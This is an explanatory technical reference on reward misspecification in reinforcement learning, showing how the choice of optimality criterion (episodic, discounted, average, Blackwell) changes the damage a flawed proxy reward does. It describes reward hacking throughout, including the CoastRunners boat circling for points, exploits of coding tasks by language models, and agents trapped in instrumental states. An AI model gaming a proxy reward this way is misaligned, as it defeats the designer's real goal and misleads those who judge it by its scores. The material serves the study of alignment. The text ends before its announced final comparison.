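# How the choice of optimality criterion changes the danger of reward misspecification

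## Proxy rewards and the four ways of scoring behaviour over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards, without being shown the right action. Engineers use the method to train programs that play games, steer robots and write code.

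The designer of a reward-maximizing agent has to supply a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does in each situation, and an optimality criterion, which combines the rewards over time into one score for comparing ways of behaving. Both affect how much damage a misspecified reward does, though people usually look for the fault in the reward function. The same small error in the reward can count once, a hundred times or endlessly, depending on how the criterion adds up the rewards.

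### States, actions and two kinds of reward

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state (such as a boat's position and speed), takes an action (such as turning left), receives a reward and moves to a next state. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Learning is a search for a better policy.

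The true reward is the reward function that captures exactly what the designer wants. Designers can seldom write it down, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, an imperfect function that is easier to measure. Some differences between the two are harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change the ranking of policies. Reward misspecification is any difference between the two that can change which behaviour is best. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward.

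The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that this one changed the optimal policy. Circling earned a higher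 score than racing, so a more capable learner with the same reward would not have raced either.

Reward hacking has since appeared well outside games, and EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit for studying it in language models. The boat is still the more useful example here because the targets in the lagoon kept reappearing. A single circuit earned only a few points, but repeating it earned many, so the strength of the incentive to keep circling depends on how the training procedure adds up points over time.

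### Four criteria

Let r(t) be the reward at step t, starting from r(0), and let E denote the expected value, the average over all random outcomes.

The plainest criterion is the episodic total. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and if it lasts T steps its score is

E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T−1) ].

T may be a fixed number, as in a game with a clock, and the best action can then depend on the time left as well as on the state. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. Alternatively, the episode may end when the agent reaches a goal, so that T depends on the policy. A reward of −1 per step then makes the quickest route to the goal the best one. In this version, adding a constant to every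 reward can change which policy is best. Adding 1, for example, makes every route score 0, regardless of its length. In an episode of fixed length, the same addition raises every total by T and changes no ranking.

Many tasks have no natural end, and there the total may grow without limit. The discounted sum avoids the problem by giving later rewards less weight:

E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ].

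The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. For an endless stream of rewards, γ must be below 1, and the sum is then finite as long as the rewards are bounded. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, which is myopic optimization.

One can also leave the weights equal and divide by the number of steps. This gives the long-run average reward per step, or gain:

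lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T−1) ].

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that average reward ignores anything earned in a finite stretch of time. Two policies that settle down to the same rate get the same score, even if one collects a large reward in its first thousand steps and the other collects nothing. Average reward is therefore a poor fit for tasks that end at a goal. The usual way to fit these tasks into an endless timeline is to add a final state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. Every policy that ends there then has an average reward of zero, whether it arrives after ten steps or ten thousand.

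The remaining criterion, Blackwell optimality, selects a policy that is optimal under the discounted sum for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Any task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, which also has the highest possible gain. Blackwell optimality is more selective than the average criterion because earlier rewards still count when policies have equal gain. The exact order of precedence comes from expanding the discounted sum into gain, bias and smaller terms.

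### The effective horizon

A discounted agent gives successive rewards the weights 1, γ, γ², …, which add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. A reward of 1 per step for ever is worth as much to the agent as 1/(1−γ) such rewards without discounting.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead | Steps that hold 99% of all the weight |
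|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

The three discount factors are numerically close but produce very different agents. A reward 100 steps away keeps almost none of its value at γ = 0.9 and about nine tenths of it at γ = 0.999. The length of a horizon in ordinary time depends on how often the agent acts. A horizon of 100 steps lasts ten seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, and more than three months for a program that makes one a day.

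The effective horizon is only a rule of thumb for where the weight thins out. The share of the weight beyond the first n steps is γⁿ, which is between 35 and 37 per cent at the effective horizon for all three values in the table. A large or endless reward beyond the horizon can still determine what the agent does.

### One correct reward, different answers

The criteria can disagree even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose an agent must choose between a lump-sum path, which gives a reward of 10 immediately and nothing afterwards, and a stream path, which gives nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step forever.

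Under discounting the lump sum is worth 10, whatever γ is. The stream is worth

γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + … = γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

The lump sum and the stream have equal value when γ¹⁰ = 10(1−γ). As γ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so they cross only once, at γ ≈ 0.944, an effective horizon of about 18 steps. The lump sum is worth more below that value, while the stream is worth more above it, by a margin that grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

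| Criterion | Lump-sum path | Stream path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 15 steps | 10 | 5 | lump sum |
| Total over 100 steps | 10 | 90 | stream |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 | lump sum |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 90.4 | stream |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | 10 | 990 | stream |
| Long-run average | 0 | 1 | stream |
| Blackwell optimality | not optimal for γ near 1 | optimal for every γ above about 0.944 | stream |

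A longer delay raises the value of γ at which the choice flips. With no delay, that value is exactly 0.9. With a delay of 100 steps, it is about 0.983, where the effective horizon is only 58 steps, so the stream can have the higher value even though it starts well beyond the horizon. The delay does not affect the long-run average. Even if the stream began after a million steps, its gain would still be 1, compared with 0 for the alternative.

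In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore constructed a case with three actions in which three criteria each select a different one. Over five steps, the actions earn total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step. These values fit endless rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step that begin after two, five and six steps. If those are the rewards, the third action becomes better than the second once γ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909, so raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 is enough to change the behaviour. At γ = 0.2, the first action is best.

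All of these answers are calculated correctly. The reward function alone does not determine which behaviour is best, and a criterion that does not match the designer's purpose can produce behaviour that closely resembles reward hacking. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) describes a small grid in which an agent had to walk to a goal. Each step gave a reward of −1, except that steps in a puddle along the way gave −0.5. By the undiscounted total, the best route scored −6.5. With γ below about 0.7, the optimal policy was to stay in the puddle, for a total of −11. The boat in the lagoon had the wrong reward, while the agent in the puddle had the right reward but too short a horizon. The two failures might look alike to an observer who saw only the behaviour, but repairing the reward function is the obvious remedy only for the boat.

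### Where the criteria came from

The mathematics is older than reinforcement learning. It began with problems about machinery, and the long-run average appeared early. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) considers a machine that makes items one at a time and may produce a defective item or break down, with probabilities that depend on how long it has run since each source of trouble was last inspected. At each stage the operator can carry on, inspect, repair or replace parts. Bellman looked for the policy with the lowest expected cost per item by studying the expected cost of making N items. If the states of the system are all linked to one another, this total grows like N times r, where r is the long-run average cost per item and doesn't depend on the machine's starting state.

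Ronald Howard's 1960 book solved the discounted problem and also studied the undiscounted one, using average reward as the criterion. David Blackwell took up both in 1962. In the paper's abstract, reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell describes a system that yields income every day, where one unit of income n days from now is worth βⁿ today (β is now usually written γ). Blackwell found the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult" and treated it as the limit of cases with β below 1. This approach led to the criterion now called Blackwell optimality. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Smallwood showed a few years later that the range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. In a finite task, the best policy therefore changes only finitely many times as γ rises, and after the last change one policy stays optimal all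 the way to 1.

### A fact about the task, or a setting

In Blackwell's example the discount factor is a fact about money, so it is part of the problem, like the prices. Dewanto and Gallagher call this inherent discounting and say it can represent either the time value of a reward, where (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate, or the risk that the process will end. If that risk is 1−γ at every step, because the engine may fail or somebody may switch the robot off, then the expected undiscounted total up to the end equals the discounted sum. With γ = 0.99 the agent faces a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average, which is the effective horizon. This equality holds only if the risk is the same everywhere, so a single γ misdescribes situations where the agent's own actions change the odds of stopping.

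Often, however, engineers choose γ because it makes learning work. Discounting keeps the sums finite and makes the standard calculations converge. Each round of updating multiplies the largest error in the agent's estimates of future reward by at most γ, so the error is guaranteed to shrink by at least 10 per cent per round at γ = 0.9, but only by at least 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. Discounting also reduces the noise that distant, uncertain rewards add to training. Tessler and Mannor trained agents with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 on Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward, and judged all of them by the undiscounted total. Results were best around γ = 0.99. Agents with lower values planned over too short a time. Performance also fell at higher values, even though the training objective was closer to the undiscounted total, and Tessler and Mannor attribute this to noise that made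 the neural networks' learning unstable.

So a trained agent's horizon may reflect what its learning algorithm could handle more than what its designer wanted. Convention also plays a part. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the traditional practice as using a fixed γ below 1 for continuing tasks and γ = 1 for episodic tasks, and remarks that nobody has established that fixed discounting suits general-purpose use, such as modelling human preferences.

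If γ is a setting, a designer who distrusts the reward function might also adjust γ for safety, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Suppose that, in the example of the two paths, the stream of 1 per step is an error in the proxy reward, like the points in the lagoon, while the 10 is real. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 10 and avoids the error, while an agent that maximises the long-run average follows the erroneous stream and gives up the only real reward. Now suppose that the 10 is the error and the stream is real. The agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 10 and forgoes an endless benefit, while the average-reward agent chooses the stream. A designer seldom knows in advance which kind of error the reward contains, which leaves the question of which criterion leads to the worst outcome when the proxy reward is slightly wrong.

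## What a reward error costs under each criterion

There is a reasonable argument that the choice of criterion hardly matters, and that anyone worried about a faulty reward should make the reward more accurate instead. The argument relies on a bound that is the same whether the agent maximises a total, a discounted sum or a long-run average.

### One bound for every criterion

To compare the criteria, put their scores on a common scale of reward per step. That means dividing an episodic total by its number of steps, H, and multiplying a discounted sum by 1−γ, which amounts to dividing it by the effective horizon. The long-run average is already a rate. Every score then takes the same form:

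score = Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

Here R is the reward function and d is the visit distribution, the share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1. The criteria differ only in how they weight time. If a policy spends its first step in a hallway and every later step in a workshop, the hallway's share is 1/H in an episode of H steps, 1−γ under discounting with factor γ, and zero in the long-run average.

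Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most ε in every state and action. Because the shares add up to 1, a policy's proxy score P then differs from its true score J by at most ε as well. Let "best" be the policy with the highest true score and "trained" the policy with the highest proxy score. Then

J(best) ≤ P(best) + ε ≤ P(trained) + ε ≤ J(trained) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy score than the trained one. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε per step, whichever criterion it maximises. This bound is tight. If two actions have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 and the proxy assigns 0.50 to both, then ε is 0.01, and the agent can settle on the worse action and lose 0.02, or 2ε, at every step. Blackwell optimality has no single score, but the bound applies to the gain and to each of the discounted sums that a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises.

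Without the scaling, the bound is 2εH for an episode of H steps and 2ε/(1−γ) for a discounted sum. The highest possible score grows with the horizon at the same rate as these bounds, so a larger bound does not by itself mean that a long horizon is more dangerous. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the worst loss from 2 to 20 and the highest possible score from 100 to 1,000, so the agent loses at most 2 per cent of that score in both cases.

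How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a small error. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that shrinking any reward function enough brings it arbitrarily close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. An ε of 0.01 is harmless if the policies' true scores differ by 0.5, but the bound is useless if they differ by 0.005. The bound also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect the length of the episode. If it does, the total loss can reach ε times the sum of the expected episode lengths under the best policy and the trained policy, and the second length can be enormous.

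### Almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy can rule out losses altogether. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to the actions in each state. Over that set, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which here means that all policies score the same under it. Such a reward may still vary from state to state. If the two rewards rank all policies identically, the proxy is not misspecified. So in practice, every misspecified proxy is hackable, provided that both it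 and the true reward distinguish between policies.

The proof is for the discounted sum in tasks with finitely many states and actions. It works because a policy's score is a weighted sum of its visit counts, with the rewards as fixed weights. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, policies with equal scores lie on flat, parallel sheets. Two reward functions that rank policies differently have sheets that cross, so from almost any point some small step raises one score and lowers the other. Since action probabilities can vary continuously, the points fill a region with volume, so there is always a policy to step to.

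In an example from the same paper, a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans, while the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues show that this pair is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it. If the robot can also act at random, the two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.6 on both rewards, while a policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

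With a finite set of policies, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Limiting attention to policies that score well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not make such a proxy possible.

The long-run average is also linear in visit shares, so the same geometry should apply wherever every policy keeps returning to every state. States that every policy eventually leaves for good do not affect the average, so a reward difference confined to them cannot make a pair of rewards hackable. Otherwise, the theorem gives little reason to choose one criterion over another, since nearly every proxy fails the test. Skalse and colleagues concede that the test is strict, perhaps too strict. It ignores both the size of the loss and the chance that training will produce the bad policy.

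### Which errors reach the agent

The 2ε bound is weak because ε is the largest error anywhere, and real proxies tend to be about right in most states and badly wrong in a few. In CoastRunners, for example, the points tracked racing progress well enough along most of the course but failed in one lagoon. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a single state is off by 1, the bound allows a loss of 2 per step, even though the loss can't exceed 1 per step.

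A reward error adds to a policy's score the size of the error multiplied by the share of the policy's visits that go to the affected states, and that share depends on the criterion. The bound also measures losses by the agent's own criterion. For example, if an agent with γ = 0.9 does something that wrecks a machine 100 steps later, its score includes only about 0.00003 of the cost, but the owner pays all of it.

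The table sets out five kinds of error. It assumes that an episode which ends at a goal pays nothing afterwards.

| Error in the proxy | Episodic total | Discounted sum | Long-run average | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bonus at every step | No effect if the length is fixed; rewards delay if the agent can end the episode | No effect in an endless task; rewards delay in a task that ends, if the horizon is long | No effect in an endless task; favours never finishing in a task that ends | As for the average |
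| Potential-based shaping for the same γ (γ = 1 for totals and averages) | No effect if the potential is zero at the end | No effect, with the same condition if the task ends | No effect | Leaves the gain alone but can decide between policies with equal gain |
| One-off error | Counts once, so its share shrinks as episodes lengthen | Counts once, less the later it comes; weighs most at short horizons | No effect | Matters only between policies with equal gain |
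| Recurring error | Grows with the length | Grows with the effective horizon | Counts at its full rate and outweighs any one-off reward | As for the average |
| Shaping built for another γ | Becomes a recurring error | Becomes a recurring error that grows with the gap between the two factors | Becomes a recurring error | As for the average |

### A constant bonus

In an endless task, as in an episode of fixed length, every policy collects a constant bonus alike, so no ranking changes. The same bonus can ruin a task that ends at a goal. Suppose the true reward is 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and the proxy adds 0.05 for every step before arrival. An agent that arrives after T steps has a discounted score of

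0.05/(1−γ) + γᵀ · (10 − 0.05/(1−γ)).

An agent that never finishes collects a discounted total of 0.05/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 5, less than the goal reward of 10, so the agent should finish as soon as possible. At γ = 0.999 it is 50, while finishing in 20 steps scores only about 10.8. Wandering forever becomes the better policy once the effective horizon exceeds 200 steps, which is the goal reward divided by the bonus. The long-run average has no such threshold, because any positive bonus beats the zero average of a policy that finishes. With an undiscounted total and a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent does best by wandering until just before the limit and then finishing.

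The endless task is safe because the agent keeps receiving the bonus after it reaches the goal. In the task that ends, the agent receives the bonus in every state except the final one, so the bonus is not really constant. A constant penalty causes the opposite problem, because it can favor ending the episode early. If the goal is worth 10 but is 20 steps away at −1 per step, reaching it scores −10, while driving off a ledge to end the episode at once scores −1.

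This problem also arises when reward design is automated. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for small grid tasks, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Their audit found two recurring faults, one of which they call reward flooding. They warn that repeated per-step bonuses in tasks that end can favour longer runs and delayed finishes, and their software flags any function under which the agent's average reward is high but it seldom succeeds. Designers accept the risk because extra rewards can greatly improve performance. On one version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without extra rewards and 97.6 per cent of the time with them, after several rounds of automated correction.

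### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can be safe if they take a particular form. Potential-based shaping starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, usually higher for states nearer the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the optimal policies of a discounted task unchanged. They also proved that no other extra reward for moves between states is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why it works. Along any path, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels against the potential that it gives up on leaving. After T steps, all that remains of the extra reward is

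γᵀ·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

As T grows, the first term shrinks to nothing. The second is the same for every policy that starts in the same place.

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) illustrates the alternative with a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, step away and touch it again instead of trying to win. If the bonus is instead γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 at the ball and 0 elsewhere, touching the ball adds 0.9 and stepping away subtracts 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the bonus.

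When episodes end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, because the term γᵀ·Φ(last state) no longer vanishes. Both Bahrpeyma and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stress this condition. It also explains why constant bonuses cause trouble. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a constant shift as a special case of shaping. A bonus of c per step is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −c/(1−γ) in every state. In the example above, that potential is −50 at γ = 0.999. Since it is not zero at the goal, it acts as a penalty of 50 for arriving, compared with a reward of 10.

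For the long-run average, the corresponding extra reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. Its total over T steps is the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so its average per step approaches zero as T grows. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) notes that such shaping leaves the total reward around any loop unchanged. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) proves that, under average reward, the agent can still recover the optimal policy when the potential depends on the action as well as the state.

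Blackwell optimality is a little more sensitive. Undiscounted shaping doesn't change any policy's gain, but it adds the policy's long-run average potential to its bias, which is the total by which early rewards exceed or fall short of the gain. Shaping can therefore change which policy is chosen among those with equal gain.

Skalse and Abate list every reward change that preserves the ranking of all policies under discounting. A designer may shape the reward using the task's own discount factor γ, multiply it by a positive number, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected amount. Only the shaping depends on γ, so a difference between the proxy and true reward can be harmless at one discount factor and count as misspecification at another.

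### One-off and recurring errors

Suppose the proxy wrongly gives a reward of 5 for walking through a one-way door, and the agent loses 0.1 of true reward at every later step in the room beyond. At γ = 0.9 the agent values the whole future loss at about 1, so it goes through. At γ = 0.99 the loss comes to about 10, so it stays out. The agent goes through if its effective horizon is shorter than 50 steps, which is the false reward divided by the loss per step. Measured in true reward discounted at γ = 0.9, the mistake loses about 1, but over 10,000 steps of operation the designer loses 1,000. Long horizons protect against this kind of error, and under the long-run average the false reward has no effect.

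Recurring errors reverse the advantage, as in the earlier choice between a lump sum and an endless stream. Suppose a boat can finish its race at once for a real reward of 100 or circle a lagoon for 3 worthless points every ten steps. It races at γ = 0.99, where circling has a discounted value of 28, and circles at γ = 0.999, where that value is 298. Under the long-run average, circling earns 0.3 per step, and no one-time prize for finishing, however large, can outweigh that. A three-state example central to the case against average reward relies on the same imbalance, and people who train agents by hand can create it by praising too freely.

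Under average reward, whether a recurring error changes the optimal policy depends on how large it is compared with the true differences in reward rate between policies. If racing also earned true reward at a steady rate of 1 per step, a false reward of 0.3 would leave the boat on course. Problems arise when the events the designer cares about happen once, as goals and accidents often do, while the errors recur.

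Giving each bonus only once per episode stops it from accumulating, but Wang and colleagues caution that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which path scores best. With a short horizon, even a modest milestone bonus can outweigh the reward for the goal it is meant to encourage.

### A reward built for another discount factor

Designers often reuse a reward function and change γ, perhaps to stabilise learning or to make the agent more cautious. If the reward contains shaping for the old factor γ₁ and the agent now uses γ₂, the extra reward splits into two parts:

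γ₁·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)·Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is proper shaping for the new factor and does no harm. The rest is an error added to the agent's reward each time it enters a state. If the new γ is lower than the old one, the error rewards the agent for staying in states with high potential. If the new γ is higher, the error penalizes the agent for being in those states, even though the designer had marked them as promising.

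The two directions differ in how bad they can get. For an agent that stays for ever in a state with potential Φ, the error adds up to

Φ · (1 − new effective horizon / old effective horizon).

Shortening the horizon from 100 steps to 10 adds 0.9Φ, and no shortening can add more than Φ. Lengthening it from 100 steps to 1,000 subtracts 9Φ, and the amount subtracted grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Using the long-run average subtracts (1−γ₁)·Φ per step.

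Skalse and Abate work through a small environment where the agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour through one extra state. Suppose an error adds 990 to the reward for entering the detour and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.99, the later 1,000 is worth 990 at the start, so the changes cancel and no choice is affected. At γ = 0.98, it is worth 980, so the detour gains 10 and looks better than the direct route even if its true return is 5 lower.

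Shaping can also preserve the old horizon after a designer changes γ. Suppose the potential of each state equals the highest discounted sum that the agent could obtain from it at γ₁. The shaped reward then averages zero for the best action in each state and is negative for every other action. The policy that was optimal at γ₁ therefore stays optimal however the criterion adds up these rewards, so lowering γ would not make the agent's optimal behaviour less far-sighted.

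### Inferring a reward with the wrong discount factor

The same dependence causes difficulties when the designer infers the reward from behaviour instead of writing it. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function that would explain a person's observed actions. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions, and the usual models include a discount factor. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally, and two other common ones assume that they act optimally with some randomness.

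All three models predict the same behaviour from a reward function and from any version of it shaped with the model's γ, so the algorithm cannot tell these versions apart. At a different γ, different actions can be optimal under them. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that if the person's γ differs at all from the model's, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the person's true one. The theorem covers any model that is insensitive to this kind of shaping, in any environment where the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

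Skalse and Abate originally guessed that two nearly equal discount factors would still lead to similar rewards. Their 2024 theorem measures the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking and 0.5 means roughly no relation. For models insensitive to shaping, under the same condition on the environment, even a tiny error in the discount factor γ means that the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. Skalse and Abate add that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an algorithm is unlikely to have the exact value.

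These worst-case results require large potentials. In the detour example, an error of 0.01 in γ and a shift of 1,000 produced a distortion of 10. With an error of 0.001, the same distortion requires a shift of 10,000. The distortion per step is at most the error in γ multiplied by the largest potential, so an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards may do much better than the theorem's worst case. The 2023 paper gives one exception, which is that the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal if only one transition carries any reward.

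People may not discount by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a large body of behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then slowly. However, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, found a case where the wrong model of people did better. Their program nudged simulated people towards a distant goal, such as keeping up physical therapy, and had to learn how the environment worked as it went. Programs that assumed a well-chosen constant discount factor γ outperformed programs that assumed the correct hyperbolic curve, which more often missed moments when a nudge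 was necessary. Moore and colleagues had picked γ to err towards nudging too often, because in their setting an unnecessary reminder does far less harm than a missed one. The result does not contradict the theorems, because the program was choosing when to step in rather than working out what people want.

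## The case that average reward is the most fragile criterion

Recurring errors often enter a reward function because someone rewards progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Designers do this deliberately to speed up learning, and people who judge an agent's behaviour may do it without noticing. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the extra reward can do serious harm even when it draws the agent towards places where a person would want it to be. They describe a three-state task in which a slight error of this kind makes the worst possible behaviour optimal for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

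### Reward and value

In the paper's opening example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, health is a terminal goal, which she wants for itself, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, which she wants only as a means. An assistant that confuses the two will keep cooking vegetables for Alice when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

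Reinforcement learning has a matching distinction. The reward of a state is what the agent receives for being there, while its value also counts the rewards that the agent can expect later. To keep the total finite, Marklund and colleagues measure value relative to r*, the highest average reward that any policy can achieve:

V*(s) = lim (γ→1) E[ (r(0) − r*) + γ·(r(1) − r*) + γ²·(r(2) − r*) + … ].

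Here the agent starts in state s and behaves optimally, so V*(s) is the optimal policy's bias from that state. A proxy reward conflates reward with value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c · proxy(s) + k = (1−β) · true reward(s) + β · V*(s) in every state s.

The degree of conflation is β, where 0 < β ≤ 1. Near 0 the proxy is almost the true reward, and at 1 it consists of value alone. The constants c and k allow for harmless rescaling and shifting.

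Potential-based shaping can also use V*, but it subtracts a state's value when the agent leaves. A conflated reward adds a share of the value for every step the agent spends in the state and never subtracts it.

### Three states

The paper's example has a common state, an instrumental state and a goal state, and the agent can choose "move" or "stay". It leaves two quantities open, the goal reward M and the probability ε of getting out of the common state. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, and with a proxy that is wrong only in the instrumental state, the task looks like this:

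| State | Next state after "move" | Next state after "stay" | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | instrumental with probability 0.01, otherwise common | common | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | goal | instrumental | −1 | +1 |
| Goal | common | common | 20 | 20 |

An agent that always moves cycles through the states. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The agent earns a true reward of 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or 0.186 per step, which is the best achievable average. Its proxy reward is 21 per cycle, or 0.206 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, nearly five times as much, so the agent that maximises average proxy reward stays there permanently. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average, because no state has a lower reward.

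The trap depends on how long the agent must wait between visits to the goal. After taking the reward of 20, the agent goes about 100 steps without any reward, when it could have collected about 100 by staying in the instrumental state. With these rewards, staying gives a higher average reward whenever a round takes more than 21 steps on average. If the agent left the common state after 15 steps on average, a round would take 17 steps, the cycle would earn a proxy reward of 1.24 per step, and the agent would behave as the designer wants.

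With the value of the common state set to zero, the instrumental state has a value of 18.6 and the goal state 19.8, so the instrumental state is almost as valuable as the goal despite its negative reward. The proxy in the table conflates reward with value by mixing about 10 per cent of value into the true reward, apart from a slight change of scale. The agent first gets stuck at a β of about 0.061.

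Theorem 1 generalises this within the same three-state task. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in the extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 are enough. For β = 0.1, that means a goal reward above 900, although the example already fails at 20.

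The theorem implies that any degree of conflation, however small, is ruinous in some environment. A small degree can still be harmless in a particular environment; with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, for example, a blend with 5 per cent value does no damage. The critical degree is roughly ε + 1/M, which shrinks towards zero as the goal becomes rarer and more rewarding.

### The geometry

Marklund and colleagues also use a picture to explain the sudden switch from the best policy to the worst. With three states, every visit distribution is a point in an equilateral triangle, and each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. The common state is at the bottom left, the instrumental state is at the bottom right, and the goal is at the top.

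The distributions that some policy can produce form a smaller triangle inside the large one. Two of its corners are the bottom corners of the large triangle, because the agent can stay in either of those states for ever. The third corner is the distribution produced by the cycle. The agent spends less than 1 per cent of the cycle at the goal, so this corner lies barely above the bottom edge and the smaller triangle is very thin.

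A reward function corresponds to a direction in the picture, and maximising it means finding the point of the sliver farthest in that direction. With a goal reward of 20, the true reward points about 2.4 degrees left of vertical, and the farthest point is the corner for the cycle. The sliver's long upper edge is nearly flat, and the line perpendicular to it points about 0.5 degrees right of vertical. If a proxy points further right than that line, the farthest point jumps to the instrumental corner at the other end of the edge. The proxy in the table points 2.5 degrees right of vertical, so a turn of about 5 degrees takes the agent from the best policy to the worst. No partly misaligned policy is the unique optimum at any angle in between.

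### The same proxy under other criteria

Marklund and colleagues use average reward throughout and do not compare it with other criteria. The comparison below is this reference's own calculation, using their three states.

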